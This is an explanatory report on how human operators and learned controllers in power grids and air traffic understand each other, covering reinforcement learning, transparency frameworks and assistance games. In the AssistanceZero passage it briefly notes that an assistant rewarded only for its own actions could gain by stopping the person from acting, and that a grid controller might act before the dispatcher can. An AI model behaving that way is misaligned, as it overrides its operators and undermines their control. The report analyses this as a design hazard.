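# Mutual understanding between human operators and learned control agents in safety-critical systems

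## What operators and learned controllers do, and why they misread each other

Researchers at the border of human factors engineering and machine learning study whether human operators and learned controllers can predict each other well enough to work together, and what designers and trainers can do when they cannot. An operator, such as a dispatcher in a grid control room, an air traffic controller, or a surgeon at the console of a robot, is the trained person responsible for a safety-critical process. A learned controller is software that chooses control actions using a rule learned from data or simulation rather than written by an engineer. It may act on its own or only advise the operator.

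### A dispatcher and an air traffic controller

A power line heats up as it carries more current. When the current exceeds the line's rating, the metal expands and the line sags until it touches a tree or a protection device disconnects it. The dispatcher has to bring the current down before that happens. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how dispatchers do this at RTE, the French transmission operator. They can change how lines connect to reroute power, raise or lower the output of power stations (redispatching), draw on batteries, or limit consumption by a few percent. Changing connections is quick, but starting a power station can take hours. Usually the dispatcher thinks of a remedy from experience, tests it in a simulation tool and then carries it out, all while watching dozens of screens.

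Every remedy therefore has its own deadline. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call it the Last Time To Decide, which is the time by which the remedy must take effect minus how long it takes to do so.

The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 shows how little time operators can have to act. At 03:01 a Swiss line, Mettlen-Lavorgo, flashed over to a tree and disconnected, which overloaded a neighbouring line, Sils-Soazza. Experts later calculated that Sils-Soazza could bear the overload for about 15 minutes. The operators did not know about this limit, according to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators. At 03:11 the Swiss coordination centre, with one operator on shift, phoned Rome and asked for a cut of 300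 MW in Italian imports. The cut took effect at 03:21 and was too small. Sils-Soazza failed at 03:25, Italy lost its remaining links to the European grid about 12 seconds later, and the Italian system collapsed two and a half minutes after that. The 15 minutes had run out at 03:16, and the cut took ten minutes to arrange, so the operators needed to decide by 03:06, five minutes before the call. Shutting down pumps at Italian storage plants, which were using about 3,500 MW, would have been a stronger remedy, and UCTE judged that shutting down those near the Swiss border was the appropriate response.

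An air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging tracks has less time and fewer possible actions. In en-route airspace under radar, two aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each close the gap by 16 nautical miles a minute, so a pair 80 miles apart will break the rule in under five minutes. The air traffic controller can turn one of them, send one to another level or, if the geometry allows, change a speed. The air traffic controller gives the instruction by radio, and the pilot has to read it back and fly it. Several answers are usually safe, so one competent air traffic controller may turn the northern aircraft behind the southern one where another would have climbed it. Software can likewise choose a safe solution that the person watching did not expect.

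### How a controller learns to act

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator when the real system is a power grid. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard textbook, and its terms are the ones commonly used. At each step, the controller receives the state s, a description of the situation. For the overloaded line, this would include currents, switch positions, power station output and forecasts. The controller picks an action a, and the simulator calculates the new state s′ and a number called the reward r. The designers use the reward to express what they want, subtracting points for an overload and more for a blackout. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, which can mean accepting a penalty now to avoid a larger one later.

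To do that, many methods estimate a value called Q. It is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The discount γ, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A controller that knew the right Q for every action would only need to choose the highest. It starts with guesses instead, and in the method called Q-learning it corrects them after each step:

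Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the earlier estimate of the step's value and a new estimate, which assumes that the best next action a′ follows. The factor α sets how far to move the estimate. A real grid has far too many states for a table of Q values, so a neural network computes them, and training adjusts the network's weights.

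Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line stands at 112% of its rating, γ is 0.95, and losing the line carries a penalty of 100 points. Waiting has no penalty for two steps but loses the line in the third, so its Q is −0.95² × 100, or about −90. Redispatching relieves the overload at once for a penalty of 20 points, so its Q is −20. Switching at a substation carries a penalty of 2 points and a one-in-ten chance of losing the line at the next step, so its Q is −2 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = −11.5. The policy switches because that has the highest Q. A dispatcher might well refuse to accept a 10% risk of losing a line just to save some fuel, and would certainly want to know that the policy had made that trade. The figure −11.5 does not show it, because it combines cost and risk in one number. A trained network does not even contain that sum, only weights that repeated trials have pushed towards outputs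 that fit the rewards. Nobody wrote down a reason at any stage, so anyone who wants an explanation has to construct it afterwards and may get it wrong.

Some controllers give operators a little more to inspect. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a grid agent trained with a modified version of AlphaZero, a method best known for playing board games. At every step of training, the agent simulates sequences of actions, builds them into a search tree, acts on the most promising branch and uses the results to improve its policy. In service, it can run with or without the search. A dispatcher could in principle look at the alternatives the agent tried if the search is on, but would otherwise have only the output.

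### Who acts, and who finds out

How much harm a misreading does depends on how the operator and controller divide the work. The harm is mildest when the controller only advises. In the demonstration that accompanies *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), the dispatcher sees a ranked list of switching actions, can test each in a load-flow simulation, and sees whether the grid would survive the loss of another element afterwards. The dispatcher then chooses. The 2023 version adds redispatching, compares it with switching by how far each lowers the highest line load, and combines the two if neither is enough alone. It also lets the dispatcher set a preference for one type of action.

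In what Mussi and colleagues call "management by consent", the software prepares an action and carries it out once the operator approves. When time is short, the operator's task differs from weighing advice, although the two arrangements are similar in principle. If two aircraft will lose separation in four minutes, the air traffic controller has to judge a single proposal quickly instead of comparing options, and approving it is the easiest response.

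In shared control, a person and software act on one machine at the same time. For example, a surgeon guides an instrument while software steadies or restrains it, or a pilot pushes on the control wheel while an autopilot moves another surface on the same tail. The machine responds to both inputs together, and the person may feel only the combined result.

In the most automated arrangement, the controller acts alone under human supervision. Railway operators are exploring systems that monitor trains and tracks, detect conflicts, decide on a new schedule and implement it, while supervisors review performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds. The supervisor learns of a surprising decision after it has taken effect. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how far people can really oversee such systems, even as regulation such as the EU's AI Act increasingly requires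 them to.

Operators misread a controller when they have a faulty mental model, or working picture, of what it does and where it fails. The failures are harder to picture because a policy trained in simulation has been trained only on situations its simulator can produce. Outside them it still outputs an action, often with no sign that the action may be unreliable. Mussi and colleagues give the example of a dispatcher who trusts the controller's recommendations too much in an emergency and skips a manual step that a congested line needed. Operators who trust the controller too little ignore good advice.

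Software misreads a person when its estimate of the person's goal is wrong or when it has no such estimate. Marot and colleagues warn that an assistant could mistake the operator's intent and get in the way. For example, if a dispatcher opens a line to prepare for maintenance, a controller whose reward counts only line loading will keep recommending closing it. Even correct advice takes up attention. Marot and colleagues describe operators as already overwhelmed by information, and expect the volume of data to grow a hundredfold or more. An extra alert at 03:11, during the phone call with Rome, would have needed to be useful enough to justify the interruption.

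### Nagoya, 1994

In one well-documented air accident, the operators and the automation misread each other. The automation was conventional, with rules specified by engineers and nothing learned from data.

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. At 11:14:05 UTC, at about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which selects the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Thrust rose and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, both autopilots came on, still in go-around mode. Neither pilot is clearly heard announcing this on the voice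 recording.

The first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to get back down to the runway. His push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, towards nose-down. Over about 18 seconds the autopilot moved the much larger horizontal stabiliser from −5.3° to −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit. The two movements roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft went on descending while its trim grew worse. At about 510 feet the captain took over. An automatic protection function added thrust, which pitched the nose up hard. The captain decided to abandon the landing, and the aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ground at 11:15:45, 100 seconds after the first slip, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

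The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve contributing factors, including that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what happens when a pilot overrides the autopilot, and that the manufacturer's manual was unclear on the subject. No warning alerted the pilots directly to the stabiliser's position. The autopilot could not detect that the crew meant to land. In that mode, pressure on the wheel did not cancel its trim commands, so it kept trimming for the climb. Airbus had already issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. But Airbus had classed the modification as recommended, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

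All this happened with automation that followed written rules. The crew of a machine with a learned policy would have had no such rules to consult, not even unclear ones. More training would not have fully solved the problem either. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission held that routine instruction can prepare crews for rare situations under stress only up to a point, and asked for a review of the design itself.

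The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had reached a more general version of that conclusion a decade earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the operator's problems instead of removing them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave abnormal conditions to the operator, who must then take over the hardest part of the job suddenly, after long stretches of monitoring in which skills fade from lack of use. Marot and colleagues apply this to control rooms, concluding that the operator of an automated system needs more skill than before and a lighter workload. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to human factors engineering itself, whose engineers tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability even though few of their remedies would work without it. Learned controllers probably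 make Bainbridge's problem worse, because they are weakest in the rare events that provide few training examples, and those same events are left to the operator.

### Where such systems work now

Several of the AI tools now entering control rooms plan ahead or advise, though they are easily mistaken for controllers. GridOptions, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses, suggests grid reconfigurations a day in advance. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) credits it with showing that even simple reconfigurations could cut line congestion by 10 to 20%. The tool covers eight substations and is too slow for real-time use. It is not a learned controller, because it screens its options by load-flow calculation.

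The prominent case in American air traffic is SMART, a planning tool for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced the contract with Air Space Intelligence in June. The software predicts traffic from schedules, weather and airport capacity, and helps coordinate routes and departure times before takeoff. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reported that SMART had debuted at several airports around Washington by September and that many experts were sceptical. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for safety-critical work, according to the aviation magazine FLYING, so they still have to separate the two converging aircraft.

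Alaska Airlines' flight dispatchers were wary of their AI decision aid at first. Bret Peyton of the airline said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that it took a while to convince them it would not "run rogue and make weird decisions". This is a manager's recollection, and it shows only that the dispatchers came to accept the tool, not that they can predict what it will do.

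In May 2026, developers showed AI tools for detecting and resolving train conflicts to an industry audience in Borlänge, Sweden, according to Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026).

AI4REALNET, a European project, works on learned controllers for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its progress report for October 2024 to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes reinforcement learning agents for the grid and the railway, and an interactive method for dividing airspace into sectors. The project tests them in a separate simulated environment for each domain. It has defined 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators for these tests, and some of the indicators measure the workload and trust of the people involved.

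## Specifying what each side has to know about the other

An operator and a learned controller understand each other when each can predict the other's decisions, relate them to goals and information, and recognise when the other is likely to be wrong, well enough for the task. Trust and workload, which some of AI4REALNET's indicators measure, can rise or fall without any of this changing. To test for understanding itself, designers have to break the definition into things that an operator or a controller can get right or wrong. For a dispatcher with an overloaded line and a controller that recommends remedies, the list might look like this:

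| Who | Has to know | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The controller's next action | A trainer pauses a simulation and asks what the controller will recommend if the load keeps rising |
| Operator | The goal and information behind it | The dispatcher names a change in the measurements that would change the recommendation |
| Operator | Where the controller fails | The dispatcher picks out the situations in which its recommendation needs checking |
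| Controller | The operator's goal | The dispatcher opens a line for maintenance, and the controller stops recommending closing it |
| Controller | The operator's beliefs | A screen wrongly shows a breaker as closed, and the controller predicts what the dispatcher will do as a result |
| Controller | The operator's free attention | The controller estimates how long the dispatcher will need to respond, and the estimate is about right |
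| Controller | What the operator expects of it | The dispatcher counts on it to redispatch at 100% of the line's rating, and it warns that it will not |

Pausing a simulation to ask people questions is an established way to measure how well they follow a situation. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) suggests using these pauses to ask people what an AI system will do next and why.

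A dispatcher can score well on such questions without knowing anything about the exceptions. If the controller recommends switching in 80% of overloads, a dispatcher who always answers "switching" will be right 80% of the time. Most of the questions should therefore come from the other 20%.

Mussi and colleagues point out that operators at the desk may not need to understand the underlying algorithm if its actions are safe, while technical staff and policy-makers may need to know how its configuration affects the whole system. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that people and AI agents can know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate.

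### Understanding without a mind

Nothing in the lower half of the table requires the controller to have a mind. Its model of the operator could be a list of possible goals with a probability for each, updated whenever the dispatcher does something. Lindley and colleagues use "understands" in this operational sense, to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It argues that researchers who credit software with a theory of mind, the human ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, are really describing the prediction of behaviour, and that effective collaboration does not require more from the software.

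They also cite an experiment that calls the controller's half of the table into question. Zhang and colleagues had people work with language-model agents in a shared workspace. Giving the agent a theory-of-mind capability did not significantly change the team's performance, but people's understanding of the agent helped. Two-way communication sometimes made performance worse, and participants reported a higher workload. One laboratory task can't establish that the same holds in control rooms, where a badly timed message can delay a dispatcher by minutes, but the result is a good reason to ask for evidence that each controller-side requirement is useful.

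One objection is that prediction is not understanding. A philosopher may mean that understanding involves experience, which Yin and colleagues believe software lacks, but no test in the table depends on that. The engineering version is harder to dismiss. Jain (2025), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, a research proposal for AI assistants to experts, notes that different models of the world can produce identical behaviour on a finite set of data, and that an assistant can be accurate while relying on spurious patterns. Suppose a dispatcher has noticed that the controller redispatches on windy days, when in fact it responds to the load on one line, which usually comes from wind farms. The dispatcher's predictions will be excellent until something else loads the line on a calm day.

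This is why the definition also requires each side to relate decisions to goals and information. Jain suggests checking whether person and software can predict each other's responses to what-if scenarios. A question about a calm day with a loaded line would expose the dispatcher's mistake, but someone has to think of it, and nobody can ask about every combination of weather, outages and demand. The objection therefore still partly holds for rare events, where a wrong prediction is also likely to do the most harm.

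The items are also worth testing separately. Yin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4, now an old model, correctly answered about 90% of questions about people's mental states but only about 50% of questions about what those people would do. An operator model could likewise contain the right belief about a dispatcher and still wrongly predict the dispatcher's next move.

### Acceptance, agreement, trust and transparency

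Suppose software advises an air traffic controller to turn the northern of two converging aircraft behind the southern one. The controller expected this advice and knows the reason for it: the turn is the shortest detour that keeps the aircraft five miles apart. But a military area in the path of the turn is about to become active, and the software does not receive that information. The controller has the northern aircraft climb instead. Measuring understanding by the share of advisories accepted would count this as a failure, even though the controller understood the advice perfectly and was right to reject it.

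An operator may need to understand a plan in order to reject it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an operator who learns that a plan rests on three constraints, knows from an intelligence report that one of them does not matter, and tells the software to ignore it. An operator who saw only the plan might never realise that a better one existed. The Dutch planning tool GridOptions is designed to rely less on the operator accepting a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) reports that the tool gives evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a conventional recommendation can only be accepted or rejected.

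Acceptance can also be right when the operator understands very little about the case at hand. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) observe in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* that a pilot who receives a ground proximity warning to pull up has no real alternative but to obey. There is no time to ask which terrain the warning refers to, so the pilot's understanding of the device has to come from training.

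Agreement is a trap mainly for people who train controllers. Jain sketches an objective in which software loses points when its picture of the world or its goals diverge from the expert's:

J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the usual discounted reward for the task. The distance d_W measures how far the two world models differ, d_G does the same for goals, and the two λ factors weight these differences. Taken literally, the formula rewards a controller for adopting the operator's mistakes. In 2003 the operators did not know about the 15-minute limit on Sils-Soazza. If they had assumed an hour, a controller could have reduced d_W by assuming an hour as well. A useful controller would have kept its own estimate of 15 minutes separate from its estimate that the operators believed 60, and warned them of the difference. Jain also wants the software to raise such a discrepancy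 and present its evidence instead of deferring to the operator. How to write that into the objective is an open problem, and Jain has not tested the formula, which is a sketch.

Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be of little use. A dispatcher may know that a controller is right 95 times out of 100, and trust it to that degree, without knowing which five recommendations to refuse.

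Trust can even rise as performance falls. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues review, participants guided a simulated convoy while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. RoboLeader told one group only that it recommended a change. It also gave a second group the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third group both the reason and the age of the information. Participants who got the reason but not the information's age chose better routes and were less complacent than both other groups, but they reported less trust. Other studies in the same review found that trust and performance rose together, so a trust score alone is weak evidence of performance or understanding.

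The RoboLeader result also illustrates the difference between transparency and understanding. Adding the age of the information made the agent more transparent, but its users performed worse, perhaps because they found the figure hard to interpret. Transparency is a property of the controller and its interface, while understanding is what the operator ends up with. Chen originally defined transparency in 2014 as "a quality of an interface", according to slides published by the US National Academies. Writers often don't distinguish the two. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, defines transparency as the operator's awareness of what an agent does and intends. Under that definition, a system that leaves its operator confused cannot be transparent.

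Verhagen makes a finer distinction, dividing the system's side into disclosing and clarifying. A rescue robot discloses its plan when it announces that it will search the kitchen, and clarifies the plan when it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there. A human partner who hears only the announcement has to guess the reason and may guess wrong.

### What the design frameworks contribute

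Human factors researchers usually call an operator's grasp of events situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the 2003 case, seeing the overload on Sils-Soazza was perception, and expecting the line to fail within 15 minutes would have been projection. The levels help investigators find where an operator's awareness failed. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, cite an analysis in which poor perception contributed to 13 of 23 offshore supply ship accidents. They attribute such lapses to poor interfaces and training, and warn against using "lost situation awareness" as a new name for human error.

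The three levels concern the process that the operator controls. Chen's situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model applies them to the software. At level 1, the interface shows the agent's current actions, goals and plans. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the agent's forecast of the results and the uncertainty in that forecast.

In one test, participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. They could explain the robot's actions and predict its future state better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only the first two, and their workload was no higher. Adding information about uncertainty did not help further in that task. In the 2018 version of SAT, the human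 also shares goals, reasoning and forecasts with the agent, but Chen and colleagues had not yet tested how much this adds.

In ecological interface design, designers display the limits of the work. A dispatcher would see how much margin each line has left and how that margin would shrink after another outage. An air traffic controller would see which headings lead to a loss of separation. Each could then use the same display to judge proposals from software and from colleagues. The display doesn't show why a policy preferred one safe action to another, so the operator still needs something like SAT's second level for that.

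The Joint Control Framework adds time. Lundberg and Johansson mark on a timeline the points at which someone can perceive, decide or act, and assign each point to one of six levels. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the overloaded line:

| Level | What it covers | Overloaded line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Routine congestion, or the start of a blackout |
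| 5. Effects | Overall goals | Keep the line in service |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs | Fuel cost against the risk of losing the line |
| 3. Generic | General plans | Reroute power by switching |
| 2. Implementations | The plan under present constraints | Which substation, which breakers, when |
| 1. Physical | Objects and their states | Breaker open, current falling |

An interface that recommends switching shows level 3. Mussi and colleagues suggest that the explanation should supply the levels the operator cannot see, such as the goal, the trade-off or a local constraint. The policy chose switching because of a Q of −11.5, which did not show the trade-off at level 4. Mussi and colleagues recommend combining the Joint Control Framework, which guides when to display information and for which activity, with ecological interface design, which guides what to display and in what form.

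Mussi and colleagues list four mental models that an operator should hold: of the environment, of the AI, of oneself, and of how one's decisions affect colleagues. Research on teams uses a similar list. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, divides a team's shared knowledge into task, equipment, team and interaction models. The clearest addition in Mussi and colleagues' list is the model of oneself. A dispatcher who knows that he habitually prefers redispatching can ask whether he is rejecting a switching proposal on its merits or out of habit. The fourth model matters because switching in one control area can push power into the next.

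The operator holds all four models. For the controller's side, Mussi and colleagues propose estimating the operator's stress and cognitive performance from physiological signals and adapting the flow of information to match. They offer this as a research direction and do not report that it works.

### The time available for understanding

Every one of these frameworks can yield more information than an operator has time to read. The last time to decide sets the limit. Suppose a protection device will disconnect an overloaded line after 15 minutes and the remedy takes 4 minutes to work. The dispatcher has to decide by minute 11. If studying the problem and the proposal takes 6 minutes, the alert is due by minute 5:

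latest alert = deadline − lead time − study time = 15 − 4 − 6 = 5

If the alert came at minute 8, the dispatcher would have 3 minutes for a study that takes 6. The dispatcher would have to approve the proposal without fully examining it, find a faster remedy or let the line trip.

Study time is the least certain of these numbers. Johnsen and Park's guideline is 10 minutes per high-priority alarm, based on a widely used alarm standard under which an operator can handle six in an hour. That would move the alert to minute 1. Their exceptional minimum is 2 minutes, about what the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 needed to decide on a course of action after birds disabled both engines in 2009. With 2 minutes of study, the alert could come as late as minute 9. Neither figure was measured on dispatchers. The first is calculated from a workload limit, and the second comes from one very experienced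 crew with an excellent cockpit layout.

A slow remedy can take up all the time available. The decision to cut Italian imports was due by 03:06, five minutes after the overload began. If study took 6 minutes, the alert would have been due at 03:00, a minute before the overload, so no explanation given on the spot could have met the deadline. The operators needed to know beforehand how long Sils-Soazza would last if Mettlen-Lavorgo failed, and which remedy to request.

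Air traffic control allows even less time. The two airliners that start 80 miles apart lose separation after about 4.7 minutes. If the radio call, the read-back and the turn take a minute and a half, the controller must decide by about 3.2 minutes. An alert would have to come little more than a minute after the start to allow even the exceptional 2 minutes of study.

Mussi and colleagues note that designers can explain a system's mechanics beforehand to build operators' mental models, but operators must keep updating their knowledge of whatever depends on the situation. Training should therefore cover what the controller's reward includes, which measurements it receives, how it weighs cost against risk and where it tends to fail, since these stay the same from one overload to the next, at least until someone retrains the controller. Operators can learn the present load, the constraint that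 rules out the usual remedy and the controller's confidence in this particular case only when the alert arrives.

Training can shorten the 6 minutes of study time. Suppose the dispatcher spends 2 minutes working out what has happened, 2½ working out what the proposal trades away, and 1½ checking it in simulation. A dispatcher who already knows how the controller weighs cost against risk might need only half a minute for the second step. Study time would then fall to 4 minutes, and the alert could come at minute 7. Explaining more at the time of the decision can lengthen study time. In one of the student experiments that Chen and colleagues review, participants made their best decisions with the most detailed display but took longer to make them.

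Neither training nor a quick explanation will prepare dispatchers for something that is both new in each case and slow to grasp, such as an unfamiliar sequence of five switching actions. When time is short, the designers can restrict the controller to remedies that dispatchers have rehearsed, or let it act alone and accept that dispatchers will find out afterwards what it did.

The same division applies to the information the controller needs about the dispatcher. It can learn the dispatcher's standing preferences from past shifts and read planned maintenance from the schedule. It has to estimate in real time what the dispatcher is trying to do, which screens they have seen, and whether they are free. If a phone call will occupy the dispatcher for the next 3 minutes, the controller must also subtract those minutes from the time budget, so an alert that was due by minute 5 is due by minute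 2.

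## Training a controller to infer the operator's goals and assist

A controller can read planned maintenance from a schedule, but it has to infer a dispatcher's current goals and risk tolerance from the dispatcher's actions. Assistive reinforcement learning trains a controller to make these inferences and use them to help the dispatcher. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from games, simulations and lay volunteers.

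### From observed actions to a belief about the goal

Suppose an air traffic controller can legally use either wide or tight separation when turning one aircraft behind another, and prefers one of them. Software that prepares the next instruction should follow this preference but is not given it, so it starts by assigning each option a probability of 0.5. Researchers call these probabilities a belief, in a purely mathematical sense.

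To learn anything from a turn, the software needs an operator model that gives the probability of each action under each goal. The usual model is a noisily rational operator, who tends to pick the better action but sometimes doesn't:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; g))

Q is the same long-term value as in Q-learning, but calculated for the goal g. β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the person almost never errs. If the preferred kind of turn is worth 1 point more than the other and β is 1, the probability of a wide turn is 73% for someone who prefers wide separation and 27% for someone who prefers tight separation.

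Bayes' rule turns these figures into a new belief. Each wide turn multiplies the odds of "wide" by 0.73/0.27, or more exactly 2.72.

Whether the software should act on its belief depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a right guess has a value of 1, a wrong guess has a value of −4, and asking the air traffic controller subtracts 0.2. If the software assigns probability p to "wide", acting on that guess has an expected value of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4. Asking has a value of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the answer is reliable. Acting is therefore better only when p exceeds 0.96.

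| Wide turns seen | Odds of "wide" | Belief in "wide" | Value of acting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −1.50 | Ask |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | −0.34 | Ask |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.40 | Ask |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | Ask |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.98 | 0.91 | Act |

The threshold depends on the operator's workload. If the air traffic controller is busy on the radio and the penalty for asking a question is 1 instead of 0.2, the software should act once its belief passes 0.8, which happens after the second turn. It will then be wrong about one time in eight.

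The calculation also treats each turn as independent evidence. If all four wide turns went around the same thunderstorm, they are closer to one observation than to four, and may not be evidence of a preference.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Real preferences are usually a matter of degree, and rarely a choice between two labels. A dispatcher weighs fuel cost against the risk of losing a line, and the weights could take any value. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward that best explains a person's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so.

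In the earlier example of the line at 112% of its rating, the policy preferred switching (a Q of −11.5) to redispatching (−20). Suppose the dispatcher redispatches every time. Redispatching is the better choice only if the penalty for losing the line is more than about 190 points instead of 100. At 190, the Q of switching is −2 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 190, or roughly −20. Inverse reinforcement learning would raise the penalty accordingly.

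But the dispatcher might agree that a lost line costs 100 points and believe that switching carries a 20% risk of losing it, not 10%. Switching would then have a Q of −21, and redispatching would again be the better choice. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in this situation, but the controller should adopt the dispatcher's penalty in the first case and discuss the risk estimate in the second.

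### The assistance game

A machine that learns a person's reward should not simply adopt it as its own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. They proposed treating assistance as a game in which the person and the machine share one reward that only the person knows. Fern and colleagues developed a similar model, but treated the human as part of the environment.

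The game has a set of states, one set of actions for the human (H) and another for the robot (R), and probabilities for the next state given both actions. The goal is a parameter θ. At the start, the human sees θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step both receive the same reward, and the best pair of policies is the one that maximises

J = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

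If the robot can ask questions, it will do so whenever asking raises the expected shared reward, as in the table above. The designers do not need to program it to ask questions or to hold back when unsure.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02 at once, but the robot infers that the person favours staples and makes 90 of them, for a total of 46.9. Making one of each earns only 1.00 at once, but the robot then makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

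A person's best behaviour can change when a robot is watching, but inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. The simulated robot chose better routes after instructive demonstrations than after demonstrations that only maximised reward.

However, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) argues that people may find it easier to do a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to consider how the robot learns. A dispatcher with 11 minutes to save a line should not use any of them on a demonstration, so deliberate teaching belongs in simulator sessions.

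### Solving larger games

Early work on assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer, because planning under uncertainty about the goal quickly requires too much computation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to house-building in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and only the person sees the blueprint.

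Their method extends AlphaZero, which the 2023 grid agent also used. AlphaZero's search requires the reward and the next state, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the network to also predict, from the history of play, which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The search samples the person's moves from the action predictions and averages the reward over the block predictions.

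PPO, a standard method that learns prediction and action together, produced an assistant that barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from acting. A grid controller that earned points only for overloads it cleared itself would have the same incentive to act before the dispatcher could.

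The assistant also needs a simulated human to practise with. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several operator models with the recordings. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, against 25% for real people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. For training, the researchers chose a combination of imitation and planning, which predicted actions nearly as well as imitation alone and finished 26% of a house in three minutes.

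In a study with real players, participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the resulting assistant than when they built alone. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant often removed the other excess blocks. These results are encouraging evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from ordinary actions. But mistakes matter less in Minecraft, where removing a misplaced block takes one action, than on a power grid, where a wrong switching action may lead to the loss of a line.

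### When ordinary inference cannot catch up

Sometimes the person has no action that would correct the machine's guess. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a task in which a person and a robot each add one block to a partly built structure. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

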